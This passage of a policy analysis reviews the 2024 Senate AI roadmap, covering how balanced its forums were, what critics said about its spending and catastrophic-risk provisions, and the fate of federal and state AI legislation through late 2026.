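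An average also doesn't show how widely the forums differed. About half of the 31 people listed for the first forum, which got by far the most press attention, came from technology companies. At the workforce forum, five of the 15 participants came from labor unions. Miller judged the national security forum perhaps the least balanced, with two civil-society groups and one union among 21 participants.

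Attendance is weak evidence of who spoke or whom the senators believed. Several people at the fourth forum told Miller that Hoan Ton-That, whose company Clearview AI sells facial recognition, got a notable share of the time. People from the same industry also don't all want the same thing. For example, some business-software companies asked for national rules. Companies could also lobby senators outside the forums. Roll Call cited figures from the lobbying tracker OpenSecrets showing that the number of organizations lobbying the federal government on AI rose from 158 in 2022 to 460 in 2023. Not all of them were technology companies. The list included AARP, which represents older Americans.

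The list does support the coalition's complaint that it was excluded. It includes only one of the 13 groups that wrote the shadow report, Color Of Change. But the coalition was wrong to say that the forum on high-impact uses included no critics of law-enforcement technology. One participant, Surya Mattu, co-wrote "Machine Bias", a 2016 investigation of software that predicts who will commit crimes. The shadow report lists the investigation in its bibliography.

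A better test of influence is to compare what participants wanted with what the senators recommended. Some people at the fourth forum suggested testing high-impact systems before deployment to detect civil-rights and safety problems. The senators left it to committees to require such testing "if necessary". They recommended the full amount of research spending that the second forum had endorsed. That endorsement was unanimous, and those present included the head of the NAACP, a representative of the AFL-CIO and Nelson, so the spending recommendation does not by itself show that industry got its way.

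The senators' search for consensus would have favored spending over rules even with a balanced guest list. It also gave companies an effective veto over rules they disliked, so the critics were right to worry about the process even though their figure was inaccurate.

### Where the money would go

AI Now warned that the $32 billion a year could strengthen "AI infrastructure providers". Advanced AI research needs a lot of computing power, and a few companies dominate the supply of cloud computing and AI chips. If the government pays for researchers' computing, much of the money may go to those companies. Barry Lynn made the same objection in Open Markets Institute's *Senator Schumer's New AI Roadmap Falls Short*, saying that the proposal came "without any guarantees" against this. Lynn, whose institute campaigns against monopolies, wanted the government to use antimonopoly law to restructure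 the largest companies, and urged the rest of Congress to ignore most of the recommendations. The senators mentioned consolidation only in journalism, and his colleague Courtney Radsch found it "deeply disturbing" that they hadn't mentioned market concentration in AI.

NAIRR is a counterexample, since it would share computing power and data with researchers who could not otherwise afford them. The senators wanted to expand it so that people in all 50 states could take part. The consumer group Public Knowledge supported NAIRR but told Miller and Hendrix that it would not be enough to stop early leaders from becoming lasting monopolies. The group also wanted Congress to study publicly run AI systems and wanted regulators to stop dominant companies from favoring their own products.

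NAIRR could make university laboratories less dependent on corporate sponsorship by giving them publicly funded computing time. But if the government rents that time from a cloud company, the laboratories could come to depend on that company for computing, and the company would gain a large and reliable customer. Government-owned supercomputers would give the public more control, though the government would still have to buy the chips. The effect on competition therefore depends on contract terms, such as limits on any one supplier's share, but the roadmap proposed no such terms.

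Such terms do belong in the bills that authorize and fund a programme, which the committees would write. But the senators listed what a privacy law should contain, and they could have done the same here. The critics' argument also covers only part of the money. Repairs to government laboratories and grants to election offices would do little for cloud companies, though without amounts nobody can say how much of the money the argument covers.

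Few of these critics opposed public spending on AI itself. Eledroos told Hendrix that there was "a lot more alignment" with the Senate on industrial policy, and that racial justice and innovation could go together. West was more skeptical and wanted the government to ask first whether AI was the right tool for a task. Matthew Biggs, president of a union of engineers and other technical workers, had made a narrower request at the national security forum. When companies urged the government to "make big bets on AI", he answered that there had to be "strict oversight" of how it spent the money.

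The charge that the roadmap offered money without rules is probably strongest on defense. Venzke pointed out that the senators supported more funding for military and intelligence uses but almost nothing that would require safeguards on surveillance, watchlists or lethal force. They requested the funding directly but, as with testing, only asked committees to consider a rule, in this case whether to write parts of the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons into law.

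### Catastrophic risk

The roadmap never uses the word "extinction", but Roll Call's report that it "made no mention of extinction risks" is misleading, because its summary of the eighth forum discusses "catastrophic and existential risks". The senators also asked committees to estimate how large the risks from AGI would be. Schumer had opened that forum by giving each of the 17 participants up to thirty seconds to state their "p(doom)", the probability they put on AI causing a catastrophe, and their "p(hope)". Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies extreme risks from AI, gave a double-digit figure. The computer scientist Stuart Russell rejected the question because people would decide the outcome rather than merely predict it. Russell told Miller that those who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in AI.

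Groups that worry about such risks were divided over the roadmap. Jason Green-Lowe wrote in the Center for AI Policy's *The Senate's AI Roadmap to Nowhere* (2024), "The roadmap has no destination." His organization, which lobbied for rules against catastrophic risks, had already published a model bill to create a government office with the staff and authority to collect information on dangerous capabilities and prepare to intervene. He also complained that Senate leaders had yet to produce any draft legislation, which was not quite accurate. The four senators had introduced a bill in October 2023, but it mostly required reports and a programme to reward people for finding software flaws.

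The Future of Life Institute, which had organized a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models, was friendlier. In *FLI Statement on Senate AI Roadmap*, its president, Tegmark (2024), applauded an "important step toward tangible legislation" and welcomed the senators' recognition of the risks from AGI, but wanted further action as soon as possible. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also took the document seriously, going through the text in *The Schumer Report on AI (RTFB)* and telling readers that there is no substitute for reading it. He found a strong "why not both?" attitude to AI's benefits and dangers.

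A month later, Future of Life Institute's *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (2024) supplied much of the detail that the senators had left out. It argues that Congress need not define AGI before regulating, because risk grows with capability and doesn't begin at a single point. It proposes requiring an independent audit and a license for any model that crosses at least one of several thresholds, such as 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training, 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), or a set score on a test of capabilities. Using several thresholds makes it harder for a developer to avoid the rules by staying under one of them, but it would also catch more harmless models. Developers would have to prove that a system was safe enough to release, and auditors could block the release.

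The institute took a position on liability that the senators had avoided. Developers of the most advanced systems would pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Developers of somewhat less capable systems would be presumed negligent unless they could show otherwise. An injured person could recover the full amount from any responsible company in the supply chain, such as the developer or deployer, and that company would then have to claim shares from the others.

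The Future of Life Institute and AI Now both wanted companies to prove their systems were safe before releasing them, but they worried about different dangers. Paromita Shah of Just Futures Law, an immigrant-rights group that helped write the shadow report, told Hendrix that the debate should move away from existential threats and toward issues such as government procurement. A single law could in principle require testing for both discrimination and catastrophic misuse, but the tests would have little in common. The Future of Life Institute's version also needed a licensing system and a central federal regulator, which several of the roadmap's supporters had praised the senators for leaving out.

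## What Congress did after the roadmap

By the summer of 2026, Congress had passed one law with binding rules on a subject the roadmap had raised, and federal spending on AI research was far below $32 billion a year. Congress had produced few of the narrow laws that supporters hoped for and little of the public spending without rules that critics feared.

### The bills of 2024

The election bills had the best start. The Rules Committee approved all three on the day the roadmap came out, and the November election gave senators a deadline. In late July the committee's chair, Amy Klobuchar, tried to pass two of them, on deepfakes in political advertising, by unanimous consent. This procedure lets the Senate pass a bill in minutes, without debate, if no senator objects. An objection stopped both bills, and Schumer expressed regret the next day in remarks published by Senate Democrats. The DEFIANCE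 Act, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people who make or spread them, had passed by unanimous consent a week earlier.

The Commerce Committee, which handles most technology bills, was slower. It had to reschedule a markup several times, Axios reported. Its senior Republican, Ted Cruz of Texas, objected to several measures, including the Future of AI Innovation Act, one of the six bills the roadmap had cited. Young had written it with the committee's chair, Maria Cantwell. The bill would have given a basis in law to the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had created. The technology industry backed it, but Cruz saw it as an extension of the Democrats' regulatory approach. He proposed replacing its text with a ten-year moratorium on Biden's AI executive order, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and anything similar. No other senator supported the amendment,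 and the committee approved the bill.

Young said nobody had ever "offered a substantive objection" to it. That was a little unfair, since Roll Call's *Schumer's AI road map might take GOP detour* quotes Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, on Republican concerns that the institute's remit was too broad. The institute's standards were voluntary, but a later Congress could have made them mandatory.

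After committee approval, the bills still needed a floor vote. In the fall, Schumer and Speaker Mike Johnson discussed attaching a package of AI measures to a spending deal or to the NDAA, the yearly defense bill. The talks had failed by the first week of December, according to Dowdall's article for the National Association of Counties, *Congress makes incremental progress on AI policy*.

Schumer gave his account on the Senate floor on 10 December (Congressional Record, 2024). He said he and Johnson had agreed that their committees should keep working to finish AI legislation that year. After the election, he said, Senate Republicans "chose to walk away from the bipartisan negotiations". Later in the speech he narrowed the blame to a "handful" of them, and he thanked Young and Rounds. By his description, he and Johnson had agreed to keep negotiating but had not yet settled what would be in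 the package.

Republicans gave policy reasons. Cruz thought the bills continued Biden's program. The American Spectator's *Chuck Schumer Is Dead Wrong on AI* (2024) quotes Johnson as saying, "We want to resist overregulating." Republicans also had a tactical reason to wait. Axios pointed out after the election that Congress had 24 legislative days left and that Republicans had little incentive to bargain when they would soon control the Senate and probably the House. Schumer's description of the timing seems right, but a party seldom makes concessions when it is about to take over a chamber.

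The AI provisions in the NDAA for fiscal 2025, which Congress passed on 18 December 2024, were almost entirely for the military, and none regulated AI generally. Mintz's *Congress Passes Defense Bill with AI Provisions* lists an AI course for Defense Department staff, a pilot program on AI in biotechnology, another on factory workflows and a working group with allies. One provision, which resembles a request in the roadmap, requires a Defense Department council to identify AI models that could endanger national security if an adversary obtained them, and to develop ways of preventing unauthorized access. It doesn't go as far as classifying them. Axios (2024) adds that the text authorized up to $500 million for regional technology hubs, which the senators had wanted to fund, but left out the authorization of NAIRR.

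### What became of the recommendations

Bills that have not passed expire when a Congress ends, so sponsors had to start again in January 2025. Republicans now held the Senate, and Cruz chaired the Commerce Committee. The table shows where the roadmap's six bills and three of its main subjects stood on 3 August 2026, according to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026). The tracker is selective, so a bill missing from it may still exist.

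| In the roadmap | By January 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CREATE AI Act (S. 2714), to authorize NAIRR | A House committee approved it; it did not become law | New versions in both chambers (S. 4441, H.R. 2385); neither has passed |
| Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 4178) | Commerce Committee approved it; it did not become law | A successor, S. 3952, has not passed |
| AI Grand Challenges Act (S. 4236) | Did not become law | New versions in both chambers (S. 3809, H.R. 7434); neither has passed |
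| S. 2330 on small-business loans, S. 2138 on automation data, section 3 of S. 3050 on financial regulation | Did not become law | Steptoe lists no successor by name |
| Comprehensive privacy law | No law | A House Republican bill remains in committee |
| Intimate deepfakes | Senate passed the DEFIANCE and Take It Down Acts | Take It Down is law; the Senate has passed DEFIANCE again, and the House has not |
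| Children's online safety | Senate passed a bill; the House did not | House passed a different bill; the Senate has not |

The Take It Down Act is the only AI law in Steptoe's list of enacted legislation. It makes it a crime to publish sexually exploitative images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a notice. Its sponsors were Klobuchar and Cruz, who had done the most to hold up the AI Safety Institute bill. The Senate passed the act by unanimous consent in early December 2024, while the wider AI talks were collapsing, and passed it again in the new Congress. President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025. The act puts duties on people who post the images and platforms that host them, but not on companies for building models that can produce them.

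On children's safety, the roadmap had asked committees to consider requiring companies to take "reasonable steps" to weigh the risks in how they design products. The Kids Online Safety Act included a roughly similar legal obligation, called a duty of care. The Senate passed the act in 2024 as part of a package, by 91 votes to 3, but the House never passed it. In June 2026 the House passed its own package without the duty of care. According to Duball (2026), in *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*, senators would not support that package largely because of the omission. Privacy legislation made less progress. Duball found no timetable for the House bill and reported that neither party in the Senate was treating it as an immediate priority.

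Young had told Axios he was "happy to call it something else" if a new name would help the AI Safety Institute bill. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Young's new bill, which uses that name, still had not passed by August 2026. At least four of the AI bills the House passed in 2026 concern small businesses, but none of these had become law by August either. Under one of them, the AI for Main Street Act, advice centers would help firms that choose to try AI.

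### The money

The best recent total for federal AI research is NITRD's $3.0 billion for fiscal 2024, less than a tenth of the roadmap's target of $32 billion by fiscal 2026. To reach that target, Congress would have had to add about $29 billion in two years, roughly three times the National Science Foundation's annual budget. Congress never passed the emergency appropriation that was supposed to fill the gap.

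Budget politics also became less favorable to the proposed spending. Andrew Lokay, an analyst at the research firm Beacon Policy Advisors, told Roll Call after the 2024 election that the $32 billion might be "a tough sell" if Republicans wanted broad cuts, though he thought defense AI could gain. At a September 2025 hearing, recorded in the Senate Commerce Committee's *AI've Got a Plan* (2026), Senator Tammy Baldwin complained that the administration had canceled more than $800 million in National Science Foundation grants and $8.9 billion in National Institutes of Health grants. Those sums cover all fields of science, so they are weak evidence about AI funding in particular, but the roadmap had called for more spending at both agencies. In November 2026, a stopgap law was funding the government at fiscal 2026 levels, according to the National Association of Counties, Dowdall's organization.

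Because Congress didn't spend the money, AI Now's warning about who would benefit from it remains untested.

### State laws and a federal regulator

With few federal rules in place, the argument moved to whether states could write their own. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a pause on state AI laws from a budget bill, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed. The pause was originally to last ten years, and a compromise to shorten it to five had just collapsed. Senators were less united than the vote suggests. Cruz, the pause's main advocate, voted to remove it once he had lost, conceding that many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter", according to *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*.

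Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican whose amendment removed the pause, argued that Congress could not block state laws until it had passed the Kids Online Safety Act and a privacy framework. The roadmap had urged action on both subjects, but Congress had not legislated on them.

Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn with the defense bill. On 2 December 2025 the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, said the bill "wasn't the best place" for such a provision, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). The law firm Fisher Phillips called this a setback for Trump, who had publicly asked Congress to revive the idea. Trump then issued an executive order calling for a single national framework. Blackburn responded with a draft bill of nearly 300 pages that would override state laws and add protections for children and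 creators, according to MeriTalk.

States kept passing AI laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, according to *New York RAISE Act*, a November 2026 article in The Paypers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The roadmap had left duties of this kind on AI developers for committees to consider.

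Opinion in Washington shifted in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at cyberattacks. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls this a "remarkable shift", most visible among Trump officials who had earlier dismissed such risks. In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would override state laws on model development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the bill did too little about advanced AI. Bullock called it the best federal proposal yet on the most capable models, but thought its preemption of state laws made it worse than no bill.

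The following month the two introduced one part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act. According to Steptoe's summary, the bill would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security and require large developers to publish safety frameworks and pass yearly audits. The largest developers would also need continuous assessment by licensed outside bodies. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the commerce secretary could suspend its development or use, at first for 45 days and then for 90. Violating such an order could cost $10 million a day.

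In September, Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed leaders for a vote on their own AI bill. The bipartisan talks had stalled by the end of the month, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

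The roadmap's critics had mostly argued separately in 2024, but by 2026 they were more united. In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Public Citizen, Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute jointly asked Senate leaders for binding standards set by the government. They also asked Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones.

On 19 November three House members, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, released another outline, according to Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). In *The strongest AI bills yet*, published on 4 December 2026, the news site Transformer compared the three leading proposals in Congress:

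- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, which sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require government approval before the release of an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, which would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models do to others.

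None of the three bills is law. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, which the roadmap had not proposed. None would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would also go well beyond the roadmap's request for a framework for testing models before release.

The four senators have not led this turn toward regulation. Schumer is now minority leader and no longer controls the Senate floor. Young sponsors or co-sponsors at least six of the bills in Steptoe's tracker, including the new CREATE AI Act, whose original version Heinrich introduced in 2023. Under Rounds's bills, Medicare would pay for some AI-based health services, and financial firms could experiment with AI without expecting enforcement action. As Steptoe summarizes them, Young's and Rounds's bills would put no new duty on companies that build AI, and neither would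 the bills the roadmap cited.

### Why so little passed

Most of the 2024 bills died after leaving committee. Committees approved the three election bills, the CREATE AI Act (House Science) and, by Cantwell's recollection at the 2025 hearing, about seven bipartisan AI bills (Commerce). The committee route deserves more blame on subjects where the roadmap's wording was weakest. On liability, for example, Hawley and the Democrat Richard Durbin did not introduce their bill to hold developers and deployers responsible for harm until 2025.

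Large AI packages have done no better than separate bills. The Schumer–Johnson package never reached a vote, and Blackburn's omnibus had no endorsement from Trump in July 2026. A bill by Obernolte and the Democrat Ted Lieu, which combines more than 20 bipartisan proposals from a House task force, had not passed by August. Obernolte and Trahan turned only part of a separate broad draft into the FRONTIER Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. This record does not support the idea that one big bill would have succeeded in 2024, though the comparison is imperfect because several of the packages also included preemption, which would have divided senators in any format.

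The year of forums used time that Congress needed. If the roadmap had come out in late 2023, Commerce might have finished its markups before the campaign season. But the next Congress held no forums, and after 19 months Steptoe listed only Take It Down as enacted. Schumer attributed the failure to the election. That fits the collapse in December, but it leaves out the objections that had stopped bills in July and doesn't explain why Young's bills were still waiting in 2026, when his own party controlled both chambers.

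That leaves the objectors and Schumer's use of floor time, which are hard to separate. One senator can block a request for unanimous consent, but 60 senators can overcome the objection if they are willing to spend several days ending debate. Until January 2025, Schumer decided whether to spend those days. He made time for the children's safety package in 2024, and it got 91 votes. After the election, Democrats' priority was confirming Biden's judges, and the night before his speech about the failed AI talks, Schumer moved to end debate on two labor-board nominees. That choice was defensible, since the nominations needed only a simple majority and could not wait for a Republican Senate, but it meant that a few opponents were enough to block AI legislation.

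The records are missing, so this is only a guess, but the most likely lost opportunity was a Senate vote on the research bills in September 2024.

The House Science Committee had approved the CREATE AI Act that month, Johnson was willing to talk, and no senator had joined Cruz's amendment in committee. That last fact is weaker evidence of support than it seems, because a senator could oppose both Cruz's moratorium and the bill. The leaders' private vote counts and the names of those who objected to quick passage would show whether the bills lacked floor time or votes. Three or four objectors would suggest that floor time was the limit, while 41 firm opponents could have blocked the bills on any schedule.

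In September 2026, senators had a draft with binding duties, the public was alarmed about AI, and members of both parties were asking for a vote. Senators still could not agree on a bill to introduce before the election, so floor time alone probably would not have been enough to pass rules for AI developers.
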